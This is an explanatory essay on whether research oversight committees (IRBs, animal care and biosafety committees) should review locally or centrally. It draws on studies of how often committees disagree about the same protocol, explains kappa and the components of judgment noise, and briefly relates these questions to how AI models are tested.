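# Local or central review: consistency, expertise and local knowledge in research oversight and AI testing

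## Review committees and the ways to centralise them

In the United States, a scientist who wants to test a drug on patients, operate on laboratory animals or alter a virus usually needs a committee's approval first. The committee normally belongs to the university, hospital or company where the work will take place, an arrangement called local review. Under central review, a body that serves many institutions decides instead. Local review came first and remains the rule for animals and dangerous organisms, but most federally funded medical studies with several US sites now go to a single board.

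Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, test those models largely with their own staff. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models from several companies. AI rule-makers must therefore decide, as medical regulators did, how much of the review to leave inside the organisation doing the work and how much to give to a shared body.

### What the three committees do

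An institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on human participants. In Britain and many other countries, its counterpart is the research ethics committee. The main US regulation is the Common Rule, which federal departments share. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the current text, *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), which requires a board to have at least five members. At least one must work mainly in science, at least one must work mainly outside it, and at least one must have no tie to the institution, either personally or through close family. A board of four employees and one outsider is therefore lawful. Boards review only work meant to produce generalisable knowledge, so a surgeon who tries an unusual operation because it seems best for the patient does not need a board's approval. *The Institutional Review Board and Beyond* gives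 the example of brain surgery for Parkinson's disease.

An institutional animal care and use committee reviews experiments on animals. The facility's chief executive appoints at least three members, including a veterinarian with laboratory experience and an outsider who represents the wider community. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*, the committee is an "agent of the research facility" and has no general power to prescribe how scientists design their experiments. Every six months, its members must inspect the animal housing and review the whole programme of care, then write a report that includes any minority views.

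The institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews work with hazardous biological agents and with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that scientists have joined together in the laboratory. Its rules come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research. The current guidelines, NIH (2024), require five members, including two outsiders who represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. Much of the committee's work concerns containment, the barriers and working practices that keep an organism inside the laboratory. Members decide which of four containment levels an experiment needs and whether the rooms, procedures and staff are adequate for that level.

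NIH is rewriting these rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) opened a draft policy to consultation from August to October 19, 2026. The draft would extend the committees' remit from recombinant DNA to biohazards in general. It would also let one or a few members approve certain lower-risk experiments on the committee's behalf, which the present guidelines forbid, according to an NIH comparison table (2026).

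All three committees can approve a project, require changes before approving it, or refuse it. When an IRB or an animal committee refuses a project, it must give its reasons in writing and let the investigator reply. Managers may stop an animal study that the committee has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not approved. The Common Rule has the same effect for research on people.

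### One protocol, from submission to approval

Suppose a kidney specialist at a university hospital has a federal grant to compare two doses of a drug. The specialist writes a protocol, a study plan that sets out who may take part, what will happen to them and what could go wrong, and sends it to the IRB's office with the consent form that patients will sign.

The office first decides what kind of review the study needs. Some research, such as an anonymous survey of adults, is exempt from most of the rules. If a study carries no more than minimal risk and falls into a category on a published list, the chair or an experienced member can review it alone. That reviewer can approve the study or ask for changes, but only the full board can refuse it. A trial that varies the dose of a drug in sick people normally goes to the full board.

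At the meeting, a majority of the members must be present, including at least one whose main concerns are outside science. A member who is also working on the trial may answer questions but takes no other part. If nobody on the board knows kidney disease, the members can invite a specialist to advise them without a vote. The board weighs the risks to patients against the expected benefits, looks at how the hospital will recruit people, and reads the consent form. Approval requires a majority of the members present.

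Suppose the members think the form understates a known side effect, and that patients on the higher dose need an extra blood test in the second week. The board sends these required changes to the specialist and the hospital. The specialist revises the papers, the board approves them, and the hospital certifies the approval to the funding agency. The trial may not start until the agency has that certification.

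The trial needs other reviews besides the IRB's. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*, Pearl O'Rourke described her experience of running a central board and listed separate reviews for conflicts of interest, radiation safety and biosafety, as well as the contracts. If the treatment were a gene carried into the body by a modified virus, an IBC would also have to approve it. After the trial starts, the IRB reviews it at least once a year while patients are receiving treatment, must approve any change unless an immediate danger forces one, and may send somebody to watch how staff obtain consent.

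### Why the committees sit inside institutions

The arrangement grew out of how the US government funded science. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, proposed that the state fund research but let scientists choose the projects and judge one another's proposals. Riley (2011), in *Federal Funding and the Institutional Evolution of Federal Regulation of Biomedical Research*, traces how medical research developed on this model. NIH's budget rose from $81.3 million in 1954 to $1.6 billion in 1968, and universities did more and more of its research.

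In 1953 NIH began to require that a committee of its own scientists review proposed studies on people in its hospital. Riley describes the policy as designed to leave researchers as much freedom as possible. Many doctors regarded research as part of medical practice and saw outside rules as an intrusion on the physician. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher published an exposé of risky experiments at leading US institutions, nearly all of them done without informed consent. That same year the Surgeon General made committee review a condition of research money from the Public Health Service. *Behind Closed Doors*, Laura Stark's history of the first board, dates the spread of IRBs to other institutions from that point.

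Riley calls the result "audited self-regulation". The institution checks its researchers, and the government checks that the institution has a proper committee. Because grants go to institutions, the institution promises the government that it will follow the rules, and it uses the committee to keep that promise. The Common Rule still reflects this arrangement. Committee members must be able to judge whether a study fits the institution's own policies and resources, and their backgrounds should suit the research "commonly conducted by the institution".

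Local review also made practical sense for biosafety because the people who understood the hazard were already on campus. When NIH set up IBCs in the 1970s, recombinant DNA was a young science and most of the work took place at large universities. According to the summary of a 2001 NIH-sponsored meeting, most of the early committees were there too, and university employees filled most of the seats.

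In its report, published in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Institutional Review Boards* (1978), a national commission on research ethics continued to rely mainly on local boards. A critique from the time, *Report on the National Commission*, called this predictable because researchers dominated the commission and assumed that boards full of researchers would protect patients well enough. This criticism concerns the commission's membership and does not establish whether local boards did the job badly. More than thirty years later, Riley thought local review was more comprehensive and efficient than a top-down system could be. Riley also wrote that the study of how well the boards work had only just begun, so the United States had settled on local review long before anyone could compare it with an alternative.

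Meanwhile, the word "institutional" has come to be used more loosely. HHS now counts independent boards, including some run for profit, among the bodies that may act as IRBs. A similar change has happened in biosafety. Later gene therapy trials needed more patients, so they spread to smaller clinics that had no IBC and hired companies to run one. Externally run committees rose from 35% of registered IBCs in 2019 to 60% in 2021, according to *A Changing World in Gene Therapy Research*. The clinic must still register the committee as its own, and NIH's *FAQs on Externally Administered IBCs* require at least two members to represent the community around each site. One company may therefore run committees for a hundred clinics, with each committee still formally local.

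### Three things that "central review" can mean

People use the phrase for arrangements that have little in common beyond the fact that a site gives up its own review.

In the United States, centralising review most often means that the organisers of a multisite study, one study carried out under one protocol at several institutions, pick one of the many existing boards to review it, and the next study may go to a different board. Every site accepts the chosen board's decision under a reliance agreement, a contract between the site and the board's institution. *The SMART IRB platform* (Cobb, Witte and colleagues, 2019) describes the national agreement that spares institutions from negotiating a new contract every time. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* (Johnson, Singleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that the boards of one research consortium, the Trial Innovation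 Network, had supported more than 70 studies through over 800 such arrangements.

Another way to centralise review is a national service, in which many committees share one set of procedures, one application form and one administration, and each study goes to one of them. Britain's National Health Service has dozens of research ethics committees, and a favourable opinion from one of them holds for every NHS site in the study. In *IRB challenges in multisite studies*, Irish researchers who had to take one study through many separate committees recommend a similar single system, coordinated under a national or regional framework.

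Central review can also mean one permanent body that hears every case of a kind. Under US biosafety rules, for example, some drug-resistance experiments need approval from the NIH director as well as the local IBC, and the public gets at least 15 days to comment. The requirement applies when a scientist wants to give a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors rely on to control it, and the microbe is not known to acquire that resistance naturally. Experiments that put new genes into people once needed national approval too. NIH had a standing advisory committee of 25 members on recombinant DNA, but its *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) proposed to abolish the committee and leave approval to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. On a smaller scale, a board at the University of Cincinnati has reviewed the trials of one stroke research network since 2014. *Ten years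 of Central IRB review* (Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues, 2026) counts 17 of these trials.

The arrangements differ in how consistently they would treat two trials, each with twenty sites, that raise the same awkward question, such as whether patients who have just had a stroke can give valid consent. If the organisers of each trial choose a board, all twenty sites within a trial get the same answer, but the two trials may get different answers because different people review them. A national service may narrow this gap because its committees share training and guidance, but two groups of people still make the decisions. Only a permanent body removes differences between reviewers across studies, because it puts both trials before the same people. Its members still change over the years, and the same people can judge a similar case differently six months later.

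### Six qualities for comparing them

Consistency means that a protocol gets the same decision whoever reviews it. Studies of separate committees show that decisions often differ. Expertise means that the people deciding understand the science and its dangers, and it counts separately because reviewers can agree and all be wrong. The Common Rule lets a board invite a specialist to a meeting, but only members vote, and they may never have seen such a study before.

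Local reviewers may know things about a site that a distant board would learn only if somebody told it, such as that an investigator cuts corners or that the clinic has no nurse on duty at night. This closeness also puts their independence at risk, because independence depends on whether reviewers can refuse a project without harming themselves or their employer. Moving the decision to an outside board does not guarantee independence, because that board may depend on fees from the people it reviews.

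Governments currently talk about the speed of review more than its other qualities. Full boards typically meet once a month, and *The Benefit of an Umbrella Protocol*, a paper on orthopaedic cancer research, cites average waits of three to four months for non-exempt studies. HHS's *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan to speed up early drug trials, puts the delay from IRB approval and contract negotiation at up to 13 months and reports that the FDA is considering a single-board rule for the multisite studies it regulates. The 13 months include time spent negotiating contracts, which a change of reviewer would not affect.

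The last quality is how far one error spreads. Suppose that any board, local or central, has a one in ten chance of missing a serious flaw in a protocol. If twenty hospitals each have their own board working independently, two on average will run the flawed study. If one board covers all twenty, there is a nine in ten chance that none will run it and a one in ten chance that all will, which also averages two. The two arrangements differ in their worst case and in the chance of a warning. Among twenty boards, at least one will almost certainly spot the flaw, though this helps the other hospitals only if they hear about it. A permanent body could repeat the mistake in every later study of that kind until someone noticed. This calculation assumes that local boards review as carefully as a central one would, which Jerry Menikoff doubted. In a 2010 editorial that *Resources to assist in the transition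 to a single IRB model* cites, Menikoff warned that when many boards review one study, responsibility diffuses among them and patients may face undue risk.

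## How often committees disagree about the same protocol

To find out whether the choice of committee matters, researchers give the same protocol to several committees and compare the replies. Some have sent out test protocols. Others were running a real multisite study, had to apply to a separate board at each hospital, and recorded the replies. A few took protocols that one committee had already decided on and asked another committee to review them.

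Committees can disagree about whether a study may go ahead, how risky it is, and what participants must be told. Refusing a trial is much more serious than asking for a shorter consent form, but papers often treat all these disagreements as inconsistency. The evidence also differs for each type.

### Whether the study may go ahead

In an early test published in 1982, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent the same three protocols to 32 boards at major US universities with medical colleges, and 22 reviewed them. Each protocol raised serious ethical issues, had a flawed scientific design and came with an incomplete consent form. The boards' judgments varied, and a substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs, according to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*. The boards objected fairly consistently to the consent forms but identified different defects in them.

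The chair of one of the 22 boards then challenged the paper, disagreeing with Goldman and Katz that more regulation should be used to make boards consistent. The chair also denied that judging a study's scientific design was part of a board's job. On that view, a board that approved a badly designed study had made no mistake, and some of what Goldman and Katz counted as inconsistency was a dispute about what boards are for.

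A few times a year, the Health Research Authority, which coordinates 67 research ethics committees in England, has around twenty of them review the same real application, which has already been through ethics review. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed the minutes of two of these exercises. In one, 15 committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion, meaning they wanted changes or more information before deciding, and six gave an unfavourable one. The other application was for a study of "safer sleep boxes", in which newborn babies can sleep beside a parent. Fifteen committees gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavourable one.

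These splits probably exaggerate the disagreement. In a normal review, the researchers answer the committee's questions in person or by letter, but in the exercises nobody was there to answer. For instance, two thirds of the committees worried about side effects or worsening infections in the herbal trial, although the application had tried to deal with both. Trace and Kolstoe think the final opinions would probably have been different if the committees could have talked to the researchers. The committees also knew they were taking part in an exercise, and some seem to have tried unusually hard while others had surprisingly little to say.

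A team led by Chris Gale avoided both problems in 2016. It was planning a randomised trial of two common blood transfusion practices in premature babies, and it sent the application to 12 English committees without telling them that their answers would be compared. A researcher attended six of the meetings and offered to speak to the other committees by telephone. The most controversial of the trial's unusual features was opt-out consent, which meant that a baby would be included unless the parents objected.

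One committee approved the trial at once and one refused it at once. The other ten asked for written replies, after which eight approved and two refused, making nine approvals and three refusals in total. All three committees that refused thought opt-out consent ethically invalid, and two of them thought it inappropriate for any randomised trial. Further discussion was unlikely to resolve this disagreement. The committees were easier to satisfy on the trial's other features. For example, nine disliked a statement in the parents' information sheet about the benefits of taking part in research, but eight of them accepted different wording.

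Committees do not always disagree. Kästner, Behre and colleagues submitted two studies to committees in Germany and Austria (*Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, 2015). One screened children for Fabry disease, an inherited disorder of metabolism, and the other tested a device that pulls blood clots out of the brain after a stroke. Nineteen committees received the children's study and 16 received the stroke study. None objected to either, although the stroke study went on hold for scientific reasons before the last committee had decided. Patel, Stevens and Puga sought approval at 14 US hospitals for a study in which nurses used a pocket card to record breakdowns in the running of their wards (*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, 2013). Every hospital's board approved it without revisions.

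In both cases the organisers had made agreement more likely. The German team first obtained a favourable vote from the committee at the coordinating hospital and then applied everywhere else. Two committees in each study simply accepted the earlier vote. The coordinating committees had asked for 19 changes in one study and 15 in the other, and no later committee asked for more than ten. Patel's team gave each hospital a kit of model forms that a Texas board had already approved. The later reviews were therefore less independent than Gale's twelve, and the nurses' study was also very uncontroversial.

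### How risky the study is

In the United States, a board's opinion of a study's risk helps determine whether one member reviews it alone (expedited review) or the full board does. Two boards may therefore approve the same study after very different amounts of scrutiny.

McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues (2003), in *Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study*, surveyed the 42 cystic fibrosis centres taking part in one genetic study, and 31 replied. Their boards rated the study's risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven boards used expedited review and 24 sent the study to a full meeting. Approval took an average of 32 days with expedited review and 82 days with a full meeting, according to figures Kästner and colleagues quote from the paper.

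The widest spread comes from a 2006 paper by Green, Lowery and colleagues, which describes how 43 US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals reviewed the same low-risk survey. The survey was part of a study of how closely care for diabetes and high blood pressure followed clinical guidelines. One site exempted the survey from review, ten gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board and one rejected it. The median wait for approval was 286 days, although Kästner and colleagues cite the same paper for a figure of 248 days. Differences in ownership cannot explain the variation, because all the hospitals belonged to one federal department.

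One of these boards judged the study twice and reached opposite results. Disagreement between boards may therefore come partly from inconsistency within each board, as well as from differences in strictness or values. Most of the studies comparing boards had each one review a protocol only once, so their results can't show how much each source contributes. If many boards are as inconsistent as this one, some of the variation would remain even if a single board did all the reviewing.

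The boards differed on the level of review even for the nurses' study, which all 14 hospitals approved. Twelve hospitals gave it expedited review, and the other two sent it to the full board.

### What participants are told

Committees disagree most about consent. *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (Silverman and colleagues, 2001) compared 16 US boards that had reviewed the same intensive-care trial. The trial tested whether patients with injured lungs did better when a ventilator pushed in less air with each breath. One board waived informed consent, five allowed staff to obtain it by telephone, and three allowed prisoners to take part.

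Silverman's team also checked the approved consent forms against the basic elements of consent specified in federal regulations. Only three of the 16 forms contained them all. Six lacked one element, four lacked two, one lacked three and two lacked four. Most research on disagreement has no such outside standard, so it can show only that boards differ, and would miss an element that every board had left out. The forms' reading levels also varied, from eighth grade to beyond high school.

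The boards in the cystic fibrosis study required anywhere from one to four consent forms. Ten of the 31 boards did not ask for children's assent, which is the child's own agreement in addition to the parents' permission. Whether a child had to agree to take part in the same study therefore depended on which board reviewed it.

Many other differences are much smaller. The German and Austrian committees asked Kästner and colleagues for 65 changes to the consent documents of their two studies. Of these, 23 concerned grammar, usage and readability, 15 concerned content, 11 concerned data protection and only two concerned the description of the risks. In two earlier American studies that the team cites, boards asked for changes more readily. In an asthma trial at 44 centres, 91% of the boards wanted changes to the consent form and 43% to the protocol. For a study that only observed children with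 a chest infection, 62% wanted changes to the consent form and 56% to the protocol.

Such changes may not help the reader much. The National Academies' summary includes a mid-1970s survey, led by Bradford Gray, of boards at 61 US institutions. The boards often altered consent forms, but on average the altered forms were no more readable or complete than the originals. Boards also differed in how often they made changes. Fourteen percent modified every study they reviewed, while 22% modified no more than a third. They were reviewing different studies, so some of that difference may have been justified.

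English committees also differ in what they notice. Angell and colleagues (2007), in *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?*, examined 54 letters that three committees wrote about the same 18 applications. The most common problems concerned informed consent, followed by scientific design. Trace and Kolstoe counted every separate point in the minutes of the exercises. The 15 committees that reviewed the herbal trial raised 130 different points, but only eight of these appeared in the minutes of more than half the committees. One committee raised nine points and another raised 37.

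Trace and Kolstoe used these counts to score each committee by the share of its points that more than half of the committees also raised. A committee that raised only widely shared points would score 1. The average was 0.23 for the herbal trial, 0.35 for the sleep boxes and 0.32 for Gale's trial. Only one committee across all three scored above a half. Most of a committee's points were therefore usually ones that most other committees had not raised.

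The score is a poor guide to quality, though. Twelve of the 20 committees that reviewed the sleep boxes commented on typing errors, grammar or formatting in the parents' information sheet, so these comments counted as a shared theme and raised a committee's score. If only one committee had noticed a real danger to the babies, commenting on it would have lowered that committee's score.

### Agreement and chance

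The splits are easier to compare when each is expressed as the probability that two committees picked at random from the study gave the same answer. The 15 committees that reviewed the herbal trial form 105 possible pairs. In 36 pairs both committees gave a provisional opinion, and in 15 both gave an unfavourable one, so 51 of the 105 pairs agreed, or 49%. The table gives the same probability for the other studies.

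| Study | What the committees decided | How they split | Chance that two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace and Kolstoe, herbal trial | Opinion | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% |
| Trace and Kolstoe, sleep boxes | Opinion | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% |
| Gale's trial in premature babies | Final opinion | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 59% |
| Kästner and colleagues, children's study | Approval | 19 approved | 100% |
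| McWilliams and colleagues | Level of review | 24 full, 7 expedited | 64% |
| Green's Veterans Affairs survey | Level of review | 31 full, 10 expedited, 1 exempt, 1 rejected | 56% |
| Patel and colleagues | Level of review | 12 expedited, 2 full | 74% |
| Silverman and colleagues | Consent by telephone | 5 allowed it, 11 did not | 54% |
| McWilliams and colleagues | Children's assent | 21 required it, 10 did not | 55% |

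With two possible answers, the share of pairs that agree can't fall much below 50%, because nearly half the pairs agree even when the answers split equally. Results in the fifties are therefore close to the most disagreement possible.

A study of one protocol also can't show whether the committees that refuse it are strict in general, however many committees take part. The five of 20 committees that refused the sleep-box study may refuse many protocols, or they may be ordinary committees that happened to be unusually harsh that day. A researcher has to give committees several protocols to find out whether they can tell acceptable ones from unacceptable ones, and whether they agree about which are which.

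Raw agreement can mislead even then. Two committees that approve almost everything will agree most of the time, even if neither reads the papers. Researchers therefore use kappa, a measure of agreement between two judges that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose committees A and B review the same 100 protocols. Each approves 80, and they agree on 74.

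| | B approves | B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| A refuses | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If the two committees decided independently, both would approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the protocols and both would refuse 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.

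In the table, B would have approved 13 of the 20 protocols that A refused. With such a kappa, an applicant refused by A therefore has a 65% chance of approval from B, compared with 80% for protocols in general, so A's refusal only weakly predicts B's decision.

Kappa is common in medicine. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, for example, uses it to measure how far pairs of readers agree about the same X-rays. Researchers often describe ranges of kappa in words. *Identification of Dermatological Conditions Manageable in Primary Care* (2026), which compares the decisions of three medical panels, calls values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. These labels are a convention and do not establish how much disagreement patients or scientists should accept.

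Kappa can be low even when committees agree on most protocols, if nearly all their decisions go one way. If two committees each approve 95% of protocols and agree on 92%, chance agreement is already 90.5%, and kappa is about 0.16. That is lower than in the example above, although the committees now disagree on only 8 protocols in 100 instead of 26. *Mobile health interventions for African adults with hypertension*, a review whose screeners rejected most of the papers they read, notes the same problem. The problem is serious for ethics review because boards seldom reject protocols outright. One US hospital board in the National Academies' summary received 168 new protocols in a year, deferred 7.7% of them and disapproved none.

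Angell's team examined letters from three English committees that worked in Leicestershire, Northamptonshire and Rutland and each reviewed the same 18 applications from 2004 to 2005. Only one committee's decision on each application counted. The other two received the application among their ordinary business, as a dummy that wasn't labelled as one. All three committees reached the same decision on 11 applications, two agreed on six, and all three differed on one. On average, a pair of committees agreed about 72% of the time, but kappa was only 0.29. With so few applications this estimate is very rough, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06, slightly worse than chance, to 0.73, which would be substantial agreement. One committee gave five unfavourable opinions, while the other two gave two each.

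Scott Plous and Harold Herzog ran a much larger test with animal committees, reported in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (2001). They took a random sample of 50 committees, each of which sent in three protocols for research on animal behaviour that it had recently reviewed. Each of the 150 protocols then went to another committee in the sample for a second review. According to the grant record reproduced by Grantome, protocols were randomly assigned to the second committee, and the study aimed to produce the first numerical estimates of how reliably one animal committee's recommendation predicts another's.

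The two sets of approval decisions were statistically unrelated, so knowing the first committee's decision did not help to predict the second's. Most of the proposals that one committee had turned down were approved by the other. In the example of committees A and B, a result like this would mean that B approved 80% of the protocols that A had approved and 80% of those that A had refused, giving a kappa of about zero.

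The reviewers also judged 61% of the 150 protocols to be hard to understand, poorly designed, or unconvincing about why the experiment needed that species and that number of animals. These protocols came from the committees' ordinary caseload, so scientists were routinely submitting work that a new group of reviewers found inadequate. When a protocol is vague, reviewers also have to guess what will happen to the animals, and they may guess differently.

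This is the most damaging result in the literature, and the study was better designed than most. The sample was random, there were many protocols, and the people who ran the test were not applicants with a grievance. However, the second committee's decision had no consequences, since the protocol had already had its real review, and a committee may be more willing to refuse a protocol when that doesn't hold up a colleague's work. The study also covered only behavioural research. If the first committees approved nearly all of the protocols, the second committees had few refusals to match, and a weak relationship between the two sets of decisions would have been hard to detect. Even with these limits, the result is not reassuring. Animal committees are still local, and no test on the same scale has shown that they have become more reliable.

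### What the studies leave out

Most of these studies are old. The American ones that found the widest differences date from 1982 to 2006, before single-board review became the rule for federally funded multisite studies. Boards also learn from one another. In *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit* (Kusterbeck, 2025), Sara Huston, a geneticist who joined a Chicago hospital's board, recalls that in the 2010s some boards handled genetic data too leniently and others too protectively, and thinks that boards now handle it fairly consistently. The article also reports a newer comparison of written procedures at 35 non-profit institutions and one commercial board. Only 53% of the documents mentioned ways to reduce bias in a study, and 10% mentioned control of confounders, the other factors that might explain a result. The boards did not review a common protocol, so the comparison cannot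 show how often their decisions differ today. It does suggest that boards still differ in practice on whether they should judge the science, the question Goldman and Katz argued over with the board chair.

Many of the papers are also researchers' accounts of their own applications. McWilliams, Green, Gale, Kästner and Patel and their colleagues all wanted approval for the studies they described. Teams are more likely to write about spending nine months filling in forms than about getting approval from every board within a fortnight, so the published record probably overstates how often things go wrong. Patel's paper is an exception. The researchers' irritation does not make their counts wrong, however.

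Small samples and missing responses also limit these studies. The comparison in the English Midlands involved three committees, and Silverman's involved 16 boards reviewing one trial. Ten of the 32 boards that Goldman and Katz approached did not take part, and 11 of the 42 cystic fibrosis centres did not reply. The missing boards may have been stricter, more lenient or busier than the rest.

None of these studies measures how well review protects participants. In a 2011 systematic review of 43 studies of US boards, Abbott and Grady found none that did. The nearest substitutes are opinions. In Gray's survey of the 1970s, between 96% and 99% of board members and researchers agreed that review had protected participants at least to some extent, but nobody counted injuries prevented. A federal advisory committee on radiation experiments later had reviewers reread 125 protocols that US agencies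 had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. The reviewers gave 14% of them one of the two worst ratings for ethical concerns. Those ratings were opinions of the documents and did not record what had happened to the patients. Nine English committees allowed the trial in premature babies and three refused it, but there is no record of outcomes to show which committees served the babies better.

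## Why committees disagree, and when that is a fault

Suppose the kidney trial runs at two hospitals, and only one hospital's board insists on an extra blood test in the second week. That hospital may treat older patients, whose bodies clear the drug more slowly. Its board may be less willing than the other to let sick people accept a small avoidable risk. Or perhaps the chair remembers a patient who was harmed in an earlier trial, or the board reached the protocol at the end of a long meeting. Anyone counting decisions would record the same disagreement whatever the reason, but a patient would think some of these reasons much better than others.

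### Noise and its components

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. One of their examples, repeated in Econlib's review of their book, is a 1977 survey of 47 judges. For one burglary, their recommended sentences ranged from 30 days in jail and a $100 fine to five years in prison.

*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, summarises the book's three components of noise. Level noise is variation in people's average judgments, as when one judge is harsher than another across all cases. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases, so a generally lenient judge may be hard on burglars. Occasion noise is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same X-ray differently on different days.

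Boards can vary in the same ways. Suppose boards A and B each rate the risk of a drug trial and a genetic study from 1 to 10, then rate both again a month later, having forgotten their first answers.

| | Drug trial | Genetic study | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board A, first month | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Board A, second month | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Board B, first month | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Board B, second month | 9 | 3 | 6 |

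Board A gives an average rating of 7 and board B an average of 5, so each is 1 point from the overall average of 6, which is the level noise. A averages 6 for the drug trial and 8 for the genetic study, while B averages 8 for the drug trial and 2 for the genetic study. If the boards differed only in general strictness, A would rate both protocols higher than B. Each of these four averages is 2 points from what you would expect from the board's general strictness, and that is the pattern noise. Each individual rating is 1 point from the board's average for that protocol, which is the occasion noise.

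Statisticians square such distances so that they can be added. The squares here are 1, 4 and 1, which total 6. Telling A to be less strict and B to be stricter would remove only a sixth of the noise. Giving both protocols to one board would remove five sixths, leaving only the month-to-month variation. But if that board were B, every hospital would treat the genetic study as nearly harmless.

Boards weigh particular features of a study differently. In *IRB practices and policies regarding the secondary research use of biospecimens*, Goldenberg, Maschke and colleagues (2015) asked 51 directors of IRB offices how their boards usually treat research on stored samples such as blood and tissue. If nobody could trace the samples to their donors, 98% said the board would rate the study as minimal risk. If the samples were traceable, 45% said minimal risk, 31% said more than minimal risk, and the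 rest were unsure or said it would depend on the study.

The directors also considered studies that went beyond what the donors had originally agreed to. Sixteen said their boards would forbid researchers from making the samples anonymous to avoid this problem, and seven said their boards would require it. General strictness can't explain that split because neither rule is stricter overall. Making samples anonymous protects donors' privacy, but it also prevents anyone from asking the donors what they want. However, the directors were describing usual practice, not reviewing a particular protocol, so some may have had riskier studies in mind than others.

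The Veterans Affairs board that reversed itself on the same survey is a clear example of occasion noise. *Are the criteria for approval sufficient to protect research participants* (2022), by WCG, a company that runs commercial boards, sets a standard that such a board fails: the decision on a protocol should not depend on who is sitting on the board, which meeting it is reviewed at, or where it comes on the agenda.

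### How boards reach their decisions

To learn where these differences come from, Robert Klitzman of Columbia University interviewed 46 review board chairs, administrators and members from 34 US institutions. In *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US* (2011), he reports that they all preferred local to central review, and that several said local boards reflect their communities' values. But none could give a clear example of communities whose values differed. One rural chair said that local people were harder to recruit for invasive studies than people in the city where the chair had trained. The chair said this was because they knew less about research and some would have to drive three hours to take part.

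Klitzman traced the differences between boards mostly to the chair's personality, outspoken members, and the institution's culture and history. Several boards had become more cautious because federal officials had audited or shut down research at their institution, or because members feared this would happen. Central boards also differed in character. Several chairs preferred the national board for adult cancer trials to the one for children's trials, and one of them complained that the children's board filled its consent forms with medical jargon.

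Board members don't always see how much discretion they have. In Klitzman's *The Ethics Police?* (2011), which draws on the same interviews, many described themselves as "merely following the regulations". But one interviewee pointed out that the regulations give no guidance on what counts as a slight increase over minimal risk in a study of children. A board that thinks it is only applying a rule has little reason to ask why another board applies it differently. Klitzman did not compare the boards' decisions on a common protocol, so the interviews suggest causes of disagreement but don't show how much each one matters.

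Three review boards let the sociologist Laura Stark record their meetings for a year, and six refused. The three had no contact with one another, but Stark said in *5 Questions With . . . Laura Stark on Human-Subject Regulations* (Rubenstein, 2012) that they reached decisions in remarkably similar ways. Members usually compared each new protocol with ones their own board had already decided, rather than starting from broad rules such as the Common Rule. Stark called these earlier decisions "local precedents" in a talk that the National Academies summarised.

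Boards that reason in the same way can therefore reach different answers because they have different histories. Suppose one board approved a survey about drug use and an employer got hold of the answers, while another board approved ten such surveys without trouble. When a survey about drinking arrives, the first board remembers the leak and demands extra safeguards, while the second treats the study as routine. Each is consistent with its own past. Stark also gave 18 boards a hypothetical study of whether companies use race when they screen former convicts for jobs, and told Inside Higher Ed that their responses were very different.

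Other researchers tend to blame such differences on some boards having less staff, time and training than others. If Stark is right, extra resources would only partly help, because a well-staffed board would still follow its own precedents. Replacing members has a drawback too, because boards usually keep their precedents in members' memories. A board whose members stay for years settles into its habits and looks for a narrow set of problems, which preserves what Kahneman calls pattern noise. But a board with high turnover forgets what it decided and treats similar protocols differently from year to year.

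Decisions also depend on what happens at the meeting. Votes were almost always unanimous, and the strongest dissent Stark saw was an abstention. Stark believes that members really did agree by the end, because whoever had the best claim to expertise on the question (a "warrant", in Stark's term) had persuaded them. A decision may therefore depend, for example, on whether the board's only heart specialist came that day. Members also treated spelling mistakes as a sign that a researcher might be careless enough to give a wrong dose. The many English committees that commented on typing errors in the sleep-box application may have had a similar worry, although a spelling mistake is weak evidence of how carefully someone handles drugs.

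Animal committees show some of the same influences. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (2013) describes interviews with Swedish members showing that personal views of ethics, hierarchies among members and the committee's traditions shaped its decisions. In a small American study from 2002, members were unclear about what they were supposed to assess. Two such committees could easily reach unrelated decisions, as Plous and Herzog found, even if both were careful.

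### The case for tolerating differences

Some ethicists think boards should be free to differ. Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan (2019), in *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?*, describe a dilemma for anyone who must regularly make complex moral decisions. They can follow a fixed procedure, which gives consistent answers but leaves out many things that matter morally, or use discretion, which takes those things into account but gives less consistent answers. The paper compares ethics review with criminal sentencing and favours discretion, with some safeguards for consistency.

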